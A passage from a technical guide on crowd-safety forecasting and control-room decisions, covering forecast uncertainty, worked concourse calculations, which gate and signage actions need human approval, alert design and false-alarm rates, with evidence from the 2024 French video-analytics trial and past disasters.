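| Yasufuku and Takahashi, same bridge | 11–20 | Score −1.11 |
| Li and colleagues, festival walkways, best program overall | 1.5 | True count inside the range in 77–83% of forecasts, depending on the sensor |
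| Li and colleagues, same program | Every step up to 60 | True count always inside the range in 39–69% of forecasts |

Li and colleagues also report that the best program's ranges held for 40 to 45 minutes on average at most sensors. That average can be misleading because some forecasts fail much sooner. At one fairly typical sensor, the ranges held for about 42 minutes on average, and for the whole hour in 62 per cent of forecasts. The remaining forecasts must therefore have held for only about 13 minutes on average, and 18 per cent of all forecasts missed the first count. A crowd manager can't tell in advance which forecasts will fail early.

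An average error has a similar weakness, because a program that is 8.3 per cent out on average can be much further out in the one zone that is filling up if the other zones are quiet. Operators should ask for the error in the busiest few minutes, and for results from more than one event. For *Model Capacity Frontier* (2026), researchers filmed the crowd leaving a university ceremony in a football stadium in both 2025 and 2026. They estimated people's positions every ten seconds for 25 minutes so that they could check a simulation against both years.

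### Forecasts and dangerous densities

Density on the Tokyo footbridge averaged 1.87 people per m², below the Green Guide's recommended maximum for a general concourse. The sensors at SAIL counted flow, but a walkway with few people passing may be either empty or jammed, so flow alone is not enough to identify danger. Li and colleagues replaced missing counts with zeros, and a live system that did this would treat a broken sensor as an empty street. The Düsseldorf tests took place during ordinary events.

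Data from the most crowded moments are scarce even where cameras run all day. *Closed-Circuit Television Data as an Emergent Data Source* (2025) estimates how many people are on railway platforms, but its error estimates were least reliable for the busiest 2 per cent of periods because it had so few observations of them. Dangerous crowding is rarer still, so most venues will never collect enough data on it to test a forecast.

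Operators can see some warning signs without a forecast. One is the slow collective looping of the Pamplona crowds, which is visible in a minute of video. *When legs and bodies synchronize* (2026) reproduces this motion in a model of people losing and regaining their balance. The model's loops take about 12 seconds, compared with 18 at Pamplona, so an operator should set the detector to cover a range of loop times rather than a single one.

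*From Crowd Dynamics to Crowd Safety* (2008), a video analysis, reports that movement in extremely dense crowds changes suddenly twice, first from smooth walking to stop-and-go waves and then to turbulence, in which waves of pushing travel from person to person. *Virtual Sensing and Virtual Reality* notes that researchers have consistently linked turbulence to crowd accidents, so it is a reason to stop the inflow immediately. Stop-and-go waves are a weaker sign of danger, since a traffic light was enough to cause them at the Tokyo Dome.

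A rise in local density can also help warn of falls, though nobody has a dependable threshold for when people will fall. *Microscopic dynamics at the Running of the Bulls (San Fermin Festival)* (2022) found that the first fall came after local density rose, but could not set a clear limit. A measure that also included speed and how sharply density changed from place to place worked better. The people studied were running from bulls, so the measure may not suit a concourse.

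These signs do not depend on knowing when the next train leaves, so they are a good independent check on a forecast. But they appear late. In the example concourse, the loops would start when density reached about 4 people per m², the operator's limit, whereas a correct forecast would give the crowd manager ten minutes' notice.

### The concourse with an uncertain outflow

The ten-minute figure in the example is based on 800 people already in the concourse, with 200 entering and 120 leaving each minute. If the outflow is uncertain by 20 per cent, it could be anywhere from 96 to 144 people a minute. With an outflow of *q* people a minute, the concourse reaches its limit of 1,600 people after 800 / (200 − *q*) minutes.

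| People leaving per minute | Net gain per minute | Minutes until the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 144 | 56 | 14.3 |
| 120 | 80 | 10.0 |
| 96 | 104 | 7.7 |

A 20 per cent error in the outflow is only 24 people a minute, but it changes the net gain by 30 per cent because the gain is the difference between two larger flows. If the inflow is also uncertain by 10 per cent, the range for the time until the concourse reaches its limit widens to between 6.5 and 22 minutes. If a train is cancelled and nobody leaves, the concourse reaches its limit in 4 minutes, which is outside both ranges.

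New counts narrow the range slowly. After one minute, the total at the highest or lowest outflow is only 24 people away from the expected 880. After three minutes, it is 72 people away from the expected 1,040, a 7 per cent difference that a camera count with a 10 per cent error would still hide. At the lowest outflow, 4.7 minutes then remain. A counter at the exits directly measures whether 96 or 120 people are leaving each minute, so it may improve the forecast more than a better simulation would.

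### When the forecast changes the outcome

A crowd forecast, unlike a weather forecast, is supposed to change what happens. Hermes was meant to give staff time to redirect people and prevent the predicted jam. In the concourse, a crowd manager who responds to the ten-minute warning by admitting only 120 people a minute keeps the density at 2 instead of the predicted 4. Anyone who later compares the forecast with the camera data will record a false alarm, and staff may stop responding to the warnings after several such evenings.

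Redirecting people can also move a queue from one exit to another. Suppose two exits can each pass 100 people a minute, 200 people a minute want to leave, and 300 are queuing at the west exit while the east exit is clear. If a sign sends all new arrivals east, the west queue disappears in three minutes, but 300 people are now queuing at the east exit. If the sign is two minutes' walk from the exits and switches back only when the west queue has gone, 400 people are already walking east. The east queue grows to 500 while the west exit stands empty. Sending three out of four people east would instead leave 150 at each exit after three minutes, and the sign could then split arrivals evenly. To predict these outcomes, the forecast has to include the effect of the software's own advice and a guess at how many people will follow the sign.

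Staff actions also affect what a program learns. If staff always slow the entrance when density reaches 3 people per m², the records will contain many evenings when density reached 3 and then fell. A program trained on those records may learn that 3 is harmless and stop warning about it, even though the staff's response made it harmless. This matters most for programs that retrain during the event, such as the one Daamen and colleagues built. The operator should log every action and include it in the data. The forecast in *Drishti AI-Event Guardian* already uses the time since guards last moved to or from a zone. A log still can't show what would have happened if nobody had acted.

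The last risk is that animated figures moving across a floor plan look much like camera footage, even when the software has guessed where half of them are going. Yasufuku and Takahashi see the intuitive picture as an advantage, and it helped them find the cause of the stop-and-go waves. The Hermes team left out animation and showed coloured areas in five-minute steps. This plainer display is safer for live use, with animation reserved for the analysis afterwards.

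### Ranges, comparisons and early action

Running a forecast several times with different assumptions shows how uncertain it is. Yasufuku and Takahashi propose showing multiple congestion scenarios together, so that facility managers and security staff can judge them from experience. For the concourse, "limit reached in 8 to 14 minutes" conveys the uncertainty better than "10 minutes", provided the screen also states what the range leaves out, such as a cancelled train. The runs should vary where people go as well as how many arrive, because even a hundred runs that all send people to the nearest exit will agree closely and may all be wrong.

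Simulating what would have happened without any action helps an operator judge warnings that seem false afterwards. Boendermaker (2022), in *Computational decision support for crowd management applications*, simulated a shopping street in Breda under many circumstances and compared each measure with a "zero case", in which nobody intervened. After an event, the operator can use the same method by rerunning the no-action simulation with the arrivals and departures that the counters recorded, correcting for any that the action changed. If the concourse overfills in the rerun, the warning was probably right.

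This comparison relies on the simulation correctly predicting the effect of a measure, and there is little field evidence on whether it can. Shima, Yonekura and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Flow Digital Twin for Predicting the Effects of Mobility Introduction*, compared a simulation with measurements in a Japanese castle park, with and without small vehicles for visitors. The predicted change in where people went had a similarity of 0.664 to the measured change, on a scale where 1 means an identical pattern. The score doesn't reflect the size of the change, so a simulation could score well and still misjudge how many people a measure moves. Organisers still use such comparisons. Scientific Computing World reported that engineers built simulations for Atlanta's eight World Cup matches in 2026 so that operators could test interventions before using them.

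When a forecast is uncertain, it makes sense to act early with measures that staff can easily reverse. The crowd manager could immediately limit entry to 120 people a minute. If the outflow turns out to be only 96 a minute, the concourse then gains 24 people a minute and reaches its limit in 33 minutes instead of 7.7. If the outflow is really 144, the measure was less urgent, and after five minutes it has left 400 extra people in the forecourt, which then holds 1,000, or 1.7 per m². That is annoying for them but not dangerous, as long as the forecourt has no other problem. Waiting five minutes for a better forecast could be much worse, because at the lowest outflow the concourse would then hold 1,320 people and be less than three minutes from its limit.

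Closing the gates completely or stopping a crowded escalator does more harm than a milder measure if the forecast is wrong, so somebody on site should confirm the prediction first. If a steward can look and answer by radio within a minute, the delay adds at most 104 people to the concourse, or about 0.26 per m², and fewer if the gates are already letting people in more slowly. A five-minute delay would use up most of the time available in the worst case. The operator should therefore post someone with a view of the concourse before the match ends.

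## Deciding which actions need a person's approval

Slowing an entrance and closing it should not need the same permission, because staff can undo the first much more easily. For each action, an operator can choose one of four arrangements:

- Advice only: the system recommends an action, and a person operates the device.
- Approve-first: the system prepares an action and carries it out only after a person agrees.
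- Act-unless-vetoed: the system announces an action and carries it out unless a person stops it in time.
- Automatic within limits: the system acts alone inside bounds that people have set beforehand.

### Where the scheme comes from

These arrangements simplify a ten-level scale from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), which reviewed how people remotely operate undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms with varying degrees of computer help. The scale runs from a person doing everything to a computer that acts without involving a person. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divided the work into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, and allowed a different level of automation for each stage. A station can therefore automate its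 counting completely and still leave the gates to staff, as Vienna did.

At level 5 on the scale (approve-first), the system acts only if a person approves, while at level 6 (act-unless-vetoed) it acts by default and the person can only interrupt it. Baum and Laux (2026) argue in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that moving from level 5 to level 6 changes the kind of role the person has. In practice, both levels lead to the same result whenever somebody answers in time, so choosing between them means deciding whether the system should act when nobody does.

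Baum and Laux treat limits that people set in advance as another kind of control. Their example is a car's emergency brake, which acts too fast for the driver to intervene, but the driver may be able to adjust its sensitivity beforehand. Such limits count as control only if someone can review how the system behaved and revise them.

### The case for each arrangement

When the system only gives advice, a person has to move each device, so a software error cannot move one. That person may also notice something the cameras miss, such as a wheelchair stuck in the gate.

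People do not always carry out an order to close a gate. *Inside a Life-Threatening Crowd* (2023), a study of the Love Parade based on eyewitness accounts, reports that the entrances closed at about 15:55, but that the western one then reopened and stayed open from 16:02 to 16:55, although police had ordered it closed. Software control would have kept the gate shut, but that might not have been safer, because the crowd pressing from outside could have brought down the temporary fences.

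With approve-first, once the crowd manager agrees, the system can change the signs, wait for people who are already on their way and then close the gate, without a radio call that somebody might miss. This only works if requests are rare. A controller that adjusts eight gates once a minute for two hours would make 960 requests, or one every seven and a half seconds. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe "approval fatigue", in which people who supervise AI agents (programs that carry out tasks in many steps) stop paying close attention to what they are approving after repeated requests. Much of this evidence comes from programmers, but a crowd manager who is also monitoring three radios is unlikely to be more attentive.

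A person can give a required approval without properly reviewing the decision. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) cites reports of military officers who approved the outputs of AI-assisted targeting systems in as little as twenty seconds. The officers reportedly confirmed mainly one demographic characteristic and did not examine how the system had reached its classification.

Fire alarms are a well-established precedent for letting a system act unless a person vetoes it. The American code normally requires an alarm to sound within 10 seconds, but Rietz (2017), in *Purposefully Delayed Fire Alarm Notification*, describes an option that allows a delay. Somebody at the control panel has 15 seconds to acknowledge the signal, and trained staff then have 180 seconds to investigate and reset the system. If they miss either deadline, or if a second detector responds, the alarm sounds. Rietz names occupied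 stadiums and arenas among the places that might use this option. FIA's *Fire Alarm Management Strategy*, a leaflet from the British fire industry, gives the recommended maximum delay in the UK as six minutes, and anyone can end the delay at once by operating a manual call point.

The American code also has an option that resembles approve-first. The signal goes only to a staffed control room, and the general alarm need not sound until a person activates it, with no time limit. Rietz describes its use as extremely limited. Both kinds of delay require a detailed response plan and official approval, according to NFPA Journal (2022).

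Fire engineers are more willing to let an alarm sound when nobody responds than to let it be held back. This makes sense because an unnecessary evacuation usually does much less harm than a fire nobody has heard about. It is harder to decide what a gate should do when nobody responds, because neither open nor closed is always safer.

A veto window should be at least as long as the check that would justify a veto. In ten seconds, a crowd manager can read a message and press a button, but cannot ask a steward what is happening at the gate. If that check takes a minute, the veto is a guess and the system is in effect automatic, yet the crowd manager may still get the blame. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) warns of oversight that gives people the responsibility to prevent harm without the ability to do so. Rietz calls even the three minutes in the fire code "a lot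 to ask of a person", which is why the code requires training.

The case for automatic control is that people act too late. Ten people died in the crowd at the Astroworld festival in Houston in November 2021. The Texas Tribune's *Someone’s going to end up dead* (2023) describes the police report, in which a crane operator says he told the production team that people were dying. He says the director repeated this to the producers at 21:25. Police said the promoter had agreed to cut the show short at 21:38, but it continued until the performer, Travis Scott, left the stage at 22:13.

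People in the command centre had already seen the danger, so better detection would not have solved this. A festival coordinator texted a security manager that he would "pull the plug", but added "that's just me". Scott told police that in a drastic situation somebody would normally have to do that. Software with control of the sound could have stopped the show at 21:25, but a sudden, unexplained silence might have sent a packed crowd towards the exits. The Texas Task Force on Concert Safety's *Governor Greg Abbott's Task Force on Concert Safety* (2022) recommended giving the power to stop the show to a named member of the production team who is on site throughout the event. It also recommended that everyone in the command group agree beforehand on the triggers for stopping it.

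Automatic control makes more sense for small, frequent adjustments. In *PedNStream*'s Delft simulation, for example, a person could not usefully have approved every change in the width of the seven gates. The risk is that software will reliably enforce a limit even when it is wrong, as the certified capacity at Hillsborough was.

### How to choose

To choose an arrangement, the operator first needs to compare the time left before harm with the time a person needs to understand the situation, check it and decide. If the person needs more time than is available, approval is only a formality. But a lack of time does not by itself justify automation, and may instead be a reason to ask earlier or start with a milder measure.

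How easily an action can be reversed depends on the crowd as well as the device. A turnstile can reopen in seconds, but the effects of closing it can be much harder to reverse. In the example, fully opening the gates after a six-minute closure would overfill the concourse before the crowd in the forecourt fell back to its original 600.

The operator also has to consider how much harm a mistaken action could do, and how much harm could follow from wrongly doing nothing. In Boendermaker's simulation of the Grote Markt in Breda, regulating the flow of people worked better than directing them or placing objects in their way. But a measure that strongly affects a crowd will usually do so even when it is used by mistake, which can make it dangerous.

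The system's authority should depend on the quality of its evidence, which can change during an evening. The software can reasonably adjust the entry rate without a person's approval while the cameras and gate counters agree, but a person should approve changes once they disagree. A forecast that depends on a guess about the next train should count for less than a queue a steward can see.

The last question is whether the person has information that the system lacks. A crowd manager may have heard that the next train is not coming, or that somebody is lying injured behind a gate. Baum and Laux distinguish people who could reach their judgement independently from people whose judgement depends on what the system shows them. By that standard, approval from somebody who sees only the software's density map adds little, and a steward who can see the forecourt is a much better check.

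Automatic control suits actions that are mild, easy to reverse and based on good evidence. A person should decide when an action could cause serious harm and somebody on site probably knows more than the software. Letting the system act unless a person vetoes it suits a narrower set of cases, where no reply probably means that the control room is busy and where a wrong action would do less harm than waiting.

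### A time budget for the concourse

In the example, the concourse reaches its limit of 4 people per m² in ten minutes. Suppose a full closure stops all inflow six minutes after the alert. These figures are invented, and an operator would have to replace them with times from exercises.

| Step | Minutes needed | Expected case | Faster case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing: further readings confirm the rise | 1 | 4–5 | 1.7–2.7 |
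| Checking: a steward looks and reports | 1 | 5–6 | 2.7–3.7 |
| Approval: the crowd manager decides | 1 | 6–7 | 3.7–4.7 |
| Closing the gates and placing stewards | 2 | 7–9 | 4.7–6.7 |
| People already past the gates arrive | 1 | 9–10 | 6.7–7.7 |

In the expected case, the alert has to come by minute 4. The density is then

2 + 0.2 × 4 = 2.8 people per m².

In the faster case, only 96 people a minute leave, and the concourse reaches its limit after 7.7 minutes. The alert then has to come by minute 1.7, when the density is

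(800 + 104 × 1.7) / 400 ≈ 2.4 people per m².

A fixed alert at 2.8 people per m² would be too late in the faster case. The concourse would reach that density after 3.1 minutes, and six minutes later it would hold about 1,740 people, or 4.4 per m². A fixed alert at 2.4 would be early enough in both cases, but counting errors could set it off on many busy evenings because 2.4 is only 20 per cent above the starting density. It is better to trigger the alert when the earliest plausible time to the limit, according to the forecast, falls to six minutes.

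Checking and approval take only two of the six minutes. If the software closed the gates alone, the alert could come as late as minute 6, when the density is 3.2 people per m². The operator can also save about two minutes by sending stewards to their places as soon as the readings confirm the rise. They can then walk there while the crowd manager decides. If the closure turns out to be unnecessary, the stewards will only have walked a short distance.

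Signs further out can also change during those two minutes. *Preventing congestion in crowd dynamics caused by reversing flow* (2022) simulated a corridor that ended at a closed gate. The crowd became very dense when people kept walking towards those already blocked, and telling people along the corridor that the gate was closed could prevent this.

Sometimes the budget is impossible to meet. If no train comes and nobody leaves, the concourse reaches its limit in four minutes. A closure that takes six minutes would leave 2,000 people inside, or 5 per m². If the software automatically reduces entry to 120 people a minute, and this takes effect after two minutes, there would be 1,680 people inside, or 4.2 per m², which is still over the limit but by much less. The news that a train is not coming should therefore trigger the alert directly, before the count starts to rise.

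### When nobody answers

If a control room doesn't answer a request, the crowd manager may disagree with it, be on the radio or not have seen it. When a decision is due within a minute, the system could send the request to the crowd manager alone at first, then to a deputy as well after 15 seconds, the time the American fire code allows for acknowledging an alarm. An acknowledgement shows only that somebody has seen the request, so the one-minute countdown should continue.

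If neither person decides in time, the system should usually carry out a milder version of the action. Instead of a full closure, for example, it could admit 120 people a minute. The forecourt would then gain 80 people a minute and take seven and a half minutes to reach 2 people per m², which gives somebody time to get to the control room. Each device also has a safe state, which applies when equipment fails rather than when people do not answer.

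Treating an unanswered request as a refusal can be a bad default. At Hillsborough, Marshall's first requests to open the exit gates went unanswered, and such a rule would have left people in the crush outside. An unanswered request should go to a deputy after 15 seconds, and staff should immediately start holding people back further from the gate. If lives are in immediate danger, the officer at the gate should be able to open it after warning the staff inside, as police did at gate A that afternoon.

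These rules work only while the people named in them are on duty. FIA describes fire alarm systems that follow one procedure when a building is occupied and another when it is not, and crowd systems need something similar. For example, if nobody is watching the forecourt, the software should no longer be allowed to reduce entry below the normal range. Staff may also be needed before the peak. Helbing and Mukerji found that the Love Parade already needed access control at 13:00, long before the expected peak hours.

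### Disagreements and overrides

A steward outside a gate may want it open while a steward inside wants it shut, because each sees a different part of the crowd. The crowd manager should decide between them, and the gate should keep letting people through at a metered rate for up to a minute while they talk. Anyone standing at a device should be able to stop it from moving if it is about to hurt somebody. Any one authorised person should be able to stop a show, but restarting it should need everyone's agreement.

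The operator has to decide in advance whose instruction takes priority when a person and the automated system disagree. In 2002, over Überlingen in Germany, the crew of an airliner followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend instead of their collision-avoidance system's instruction to climb. The crew of another aircraft were also descending, as their own system instructed, and the two aircraft collided, killing 71 people. It would have been safer for both crews to follow the same rule, whether that was to obey the controller or to obey the system.

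Software may also calculate that a person's decision was wrong. If the crowd manager closes a gate because somebody is lying injured behind it, the cameras may show an empty passage and the software may try to reopen the gate. The software should be able to display a warning but not reverse the decision. Letting software override people can be dangerous. In two Boeing 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people, flight-control software acting on false sensor data repeatedly pushed the nose down after the pilots had raised it.

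A human decision still needs an end point, because people forget to cancel it. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) describes interventions that last for a set time or until the situation changes, such as a driver taking over until the car has passed a construction site. The crowd manager should likewise enter an end point with each decision, such as "for five minutes" or "until the ambulance leaves". When that point comes, the system should request the manager's approval before it changes anything.

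A full closure needs a stricter rule because the people outside cannot rely on somebody remembering them. The gate's three-minute timer should apply regardless of who ordered the closure, and should give a warning before it runs out.

### A table of authority

The table below applies these rules to the example station and, in its last row, to a concert venue. Its numbers are starting points for exercises, not standards. It omits two actions that should never wait for approval: releasing escape doors for people who want to leave, and pressing an escalator's emergency stop when somebody is trapped.

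| Action | Arrangement | Who decides or can intervene | Conditions | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change a sign to a prepared message | Automatic within limits | Any control-room operator can change it back | There is room where the sign sends people | The message expires after ten minutes |
| Play a prepared crowd announcement | Approve-first | Crowd manager or deputy | Somebody has checked who will hear it and where they will go | No announcement; stewards inform people nearby |
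| Meter entry at 120 to 200 people a minute | Automatic within limits | Crowd manager or gate steward can fix the rate | Forecourt below 2 people per m²; two counts agree | If a condition fails, keep the last rate and call a steward |
| Meter entry below 120 a minute | Act-unless-vetoed, after one minute | Crowd manager | A steward has confirmed space outside; three minutes at most | Go ahead if the conditions hold; otherwise stay at 120 |
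| Close an entrance fully | Approve-first | Crowd manager | Signs changed; stewards on both sides; three-minute timer | Admit 120 a minute and call the deputy |
| Stop a crowded escalator slowly | Approve-first | Staff member at the landing | Boarding has stopped; riders have heard a warning | Keep boarding closed; if the landing is full, stop slowly after a warning |
| Open an exit gate inward | Advice only | Crowd manager; officer at the gate if lives are in immediate danger | Room inside; way to full areas closed; staff inside warned | Ask the deputy after 15 seconds; hold arrivals further away |
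| Stop a show | Advice only | Any person with authority to stop the show | Triggers agreed beforehand; performer and sound engineer know the signal | The next authorised person decides within a minute |

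## Designing alerts that crowd managers can act on

To approve an action in time, a crowd manager must notice the request, understand it and believe it. The request usually arrives as an alert amid radio calls and other alerts. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, offers a good test in *Why is alarm management an issue?*: every alarm should be relevant, have a defined response and leave enough time to carry it out.

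### What an alert should contain

At a site where staff set the entry rate, an alert for the example concourse could look like this:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Place | Station concourse, most crowded at the foot of the east stairs |
| Measured value | 2.4 people per m² on average, ten seconds ago |
| Trend | Up from 2.0 in about two minutes |
| Time left | 6 to 11 minutes until the limit of 4 |
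| Confidence | Cameras and gate counters agree; assumes the next train runs |
| Live picture | The camera facing the east stairs |
| Proposed action | Reduce entry from 200 to 120 people a minute |
| Where people will go | 80 a minute will wait in the forecourt, which has room for 15 minutes |

When this six-minute alert appears, the concourse holds about 976 people and has room for 624 more. If it gains 56 to 104 people a minute, it will fill in 6 to 11 minutes.

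Without the trend, 2.4 people per m² could be normal for a busy evening. The confidence line states the assumption most likely to be wrong. This is more useful than "87 per cent confident" because a crowd manager can check whether a train is running. The last line matters because whoever approves the action is also responsible for the people it leaves waiting.

In the French trial of camera software around the 2024 Olympics, alerts gave staff only the camera, date, time and type of event, according to the official evaluation, Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025). Nothing on the picture marked what had caused the alert, and staff at the national railway, SNCF, sometimes had trouble finding it. RATP, which runs the Paris metro, would have liked such a mark, but SNCF preferred its staff to examine the picture without the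 software influencing them. For crowding, a reasonable compromise is to show the plain picture first and let staff switch on an outline.

Paris police officers also asked for a sound with each alert so that they would not have to watch the screen constantly. They complained about having to use three separate interfaces.

### Present density and forecasts

Staff can check an alert about present density, such as "Concourse is at 4 people per m²", on camera. A forecast alert, such as "Concourse could reach 4 in six minutes if the 22:10 is late", describes something that has not happened yet. The live picture may look normal, so staff who check only the cameras will probably dismiss the alert. The two kinds of alert therefore need different wording and different sounds, and a forecast alert should open with the predicted curve and the assumptions behind it, so that staff know what to check.

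A forecast alert is also more likely to prove false. *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts* (2026), a paper on driving, notes that the earlier an alert comes, the greater the chance that the threat disappears. Early warnings do help people respond, though. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, Song and Wolfe (2026) showed dashcam videos to 46 young drivers, who had to report which side a hazard was on. On average, they answered 77 milliseconds after the hazard began when a beep came half a second before it, and 289 milliseconds after when the beep came at its start. Their accuracy fell by about three percentage points compared with videos without beeps. A control room works in minutes rather than milliseconds, so the experiment supports only the general idea that early warnings can help people respond, but with somewhat lower accuracy.

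A venue needs both forecast alerts and present-density alerts. In the concourse, an alert at the limit of 4 people per m² would leave no time for a six-minute closure, but it would still catch a crowd that the forecast had missed. If a forecast comes true, its alert should change to a present-density alert, without a second one appearing beside it. The operator should also keep separate statistics for the two kinds, because a forecast that prompted successful action will look false afterwards.

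### The French trial

The French trial is the best public record of how such alerts perform in live use. A temporary law allowed the software to flag eight kinds of event, including excessive density, sudden crowd movements, people in forbidden areas and unattended objects. The software could not operate any device. The Paris police, SNCF, RATP and the city of Cannes tried it at about thirty events with around 800 cameras. Cannes used software from Videtics, and the others used a product from Wintics.

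Dumont and de La Gontrie (2025), in *Bilan de la mise en œuvre de la loi du 19 mai*, a report for the French Senate, judged the software broadly satisfactory for density. This table combines their figures with the evaluation committee's raw counts:

| User and period | Type of alert | Alerts | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RATP, Olympics | Density | 346 | 305 | 88% |
| RATP, Olympics | Forbidden area | 1,546 | 1,222 | 79% |
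| RATP, Olympics | Unattended object | 193 | 42 | 22% |
| SNCF, six events | Density | 28 | 28 | 100% |
| SNCF, six events | Forbidden area | 893 | 660 | 74% |
| SNCF, six events | Unattended object | 629 | 206 | 33% |
| Paris police, Paralympics | Density | 401 | 359 | 90% |

Some figures in the Senate report are wrong. It lists 1,302 RATP alerts for unattended objects, but the committee counted 193. It also says that 23 per cent of SNCF's 1,552 object alerts were correct, but 1,552 is SNCF's total for all alert types. Of the 629 object alerts, 206 (33 per cent) were correct. For RATP, it puts forbidden-area and density alerts at 80 and 15 per cent of the total, which add up to 95 per cent, not the 91 per cent it also reports. The raw counts give 74 and 17 per cent. The density results of 88 and 100 per cent match the counts.

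Alerts for sudden crowd movement were barely tested. SNCF received two, one of them correct, and the police received two correct ones during the Paralympics. RATP had set the speed that triggers an alert so high that it received none during the Olympics. The software could also mistake a group of people calmly walking the same way for a sudden movement. Both reports call the results "uncertain", which seems too favourable given so few cases.

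#### Correct alerts that nobody needed

Staff considered one of RATP's 305 correct density alerts operationally relevant. The Comité d'évaluation reports that no density alert in the trial required sending a team. Staff were usually already present where crowds formed, and Paris had an exceptional number of them that summer. In *Bilan des jeux olympiques et paralympiques dans le domaine de la sécurité*, a report for the National Assembly, Martineau and Peu (2025) credit the security of the Games mainly to people on the ground, including 30,000 police and gendarmes on each day of competition. They think it is too early to judge the software.

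Across all types of event, SNCF staff handled 1,012 of the 1,552 alerts and judged 357 of them relevant, or 35 per cent. The share was 57 per cent for forbidden areas, 10 per cent for objects and 100 per cent for density. None of those density alerts led to an intervention, which shows how loosely "relevant" can be defined. During the Olympics, 81 of SNCF's 102 correct object alerts were for cleaning equipment. *Employing Eye Trackers to Reduce Nuisance Alarms* (2025) calls alarms that ignore the context "nuisance alarms", as distinct from false ones. More accurate detection will not remove them, because the software has already detected the object correctly.

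An alert is also useless if nobody can respond. SNCF therefore left the software out of stations where staff could not arrive in time.

#### What calibration changed

Before using the software, staff drew a detection area for each camera, chose thresholds and tested them on site. During SNCF's 23 days of preparation, 34 per cent of the 662 alerts were correct, compared with about 58 per cent in live operation. The software did not learn from the cameras, so better settings probably explain much of the improvement, though the mix of events also changed.

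Settings that work one week can fail the next. Staff calibrated cameras in good weather before the Olympics, then had to switch some off temporarily when heavy rain fell at the start of the Games. At the Gare du Nord, the software mistook puddles and newly installed furniture for unattended objects. A knock to a camera also shifts its detection area, which causes false alarms and missed detections.

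Some of the good results came from setting the software to detect less. Users often set the density alert to go off only when more than ten people are at a density above 5 per m², and at the Cannes film festival it never went off. This avoids bothering staff, but the example concourse should have stopped filling at a lower density.

#### Missed detections

A figure such as 88 per cent correct covers only the alerts the software raised, so it does not show how many dangerous situations the software missed. The trial hardly measured these misses. SNCF designed an indicator for them but had no time to stage the tests. It did compare incident reports with the alerts and found no incident that the software should have caught on the cameras it was monitoring.

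That comparison included crowding at the Gare de Lyon on 30 July 2024. None of the cameras set up to detect density covered the crowded area, so the software had not technically missed anything. An operator should count gaps in camera coverage as missed detections, just like algorithm failures, because the difference doesn't matter to passengers and staff.

### Why most alerts about rare dangers are false

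Suppose software checks 100 cameras once a minute for five hours. That makes 100 × 60 × 5 = 30,000 checks. Three of them show a real danger. The software detects 90 per cent of dangers and raises a false alarm in 0.1 per cent of the other checks. On average, it produces 3 × 0.9 = 2.7 real alerts and 29,997 × 0.001 ≈ 30 false ones. The share of alerts that are real is

2.7 / (2.7 + 30) ≈ 8 per cent.

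Most evenings pass without any danger, and on those evenings all 30 alerts would be false, even though a vendor could truthfully say that this software is right in 99.9 per cent of checks.

Much more than 8 per cent of the French density alerts were real because the condition they detected is common. Many places in a busy metro station exceed a density threshold during the Olympics, but very few become dangerous. If only operationally relevant alerts count as real, RATP's share falls from 88 per cent to 1 in 346, or 0.3 per cent.

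Changing the threshold trades one kind of error for the other. These three settings are invented but show the pattern:

| Setting | Detects | False-alarm rate | Dangers missed, of 3 | False alerts | Share of alerts real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 99% | 1% | 0.03 | 300 | 1% |
| Middle | 90% | 0.1% | 0.3 | 30 | 8% |
| Strict | 60% | 0.01% | 1.2 | 3 | 38% |

A missed crush can kill people, while a false alarm may take up a minute of somebody's time, so it makes sense to accept many false alarms for each danger detected. But at one minute each, 300 false alarms would occupy one person for the full five hours, and that person would probably stop looking carefully long before the end. The strict setting is more pleasant to work with but misses more than one danger in three. Since no threshold avoids this trade-off, the operator should write down which rates it has accepted and why.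 Otherwise, because people complain about false alarms but not about missing alerts, their complaints will push the threshold up.

Better evidence can reduce both false alarms and missed detections. A gate counter or a steward is a better second source than another reading from the same camera, because a puddle that causes a false alarm now will still be there in a minute. If the camera's errors were independent, requiring two readings in a row would cut the false-alarm rate from one in a thousand to one in a million, while detection would fall from 90 to 81 per cent. Because they are not independent, the false-alarm rate would fall by less.

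### How false alarms change people's response

*Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (2019) explains that designers in safety-related work usually set thresholds very low to avoid missing anything. Frequent false alarms can then reduce trust, and people respond more slowly or less often. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect. *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* (2020) cites hospital studies in which 80 to 99 per cent of alarms were false or clinically insignificant. Staff may silence, disable or ignore such alarms. The middle setting above, at which 92 per cent of alerts are false, falls within that range.

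The evidence on false alarms is mixed. Song and Wolfe cite simulator studies in which warnings made drivers brake sooner, even when more than 20 per cent of the warnings were false. But a driver is already looking at the road and can judge a warning at a glance, while a crowd manager has to open a camera view or call a steward to check one. False alarms are therefore probably more harmful in a control room.

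People may tolerate false alarms better if they can see the cause. One SNCF operator told the committee that false alarms did not bother him because he always understood why they happened. At Cannes, where the system produced thousands of alerts, police officers called it "discouraging". They became more positive after staff and the vendor raised thresholds and chose better cameras for later events.

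Staff can also trust the system too much when it is silent. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* uses "reliance" for the tendency to assume that nothing is wrong when there is no alarm. A system with few false alarms can encourage reliance, which makes a missed detection more dangerous because staff have stopped looking for themselves. The map should therefore clearly mark areas the software is not monitoring, rather than show them in the same green as an empty platform.

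### How many alerts one person can handle

Process industries such as oil refining have dealt with this problem for decades. At the Milford Haven refinery in Wales in 1994, two operators faced 275 alarms in the last ten minutes before an explosion, about one every two seconds. According to the IChemE (Institution of Chemical Engineers) Safety Centre, the alarms came so fast that operators cancelled them as a nuisance without necessarily recognising what they meant.

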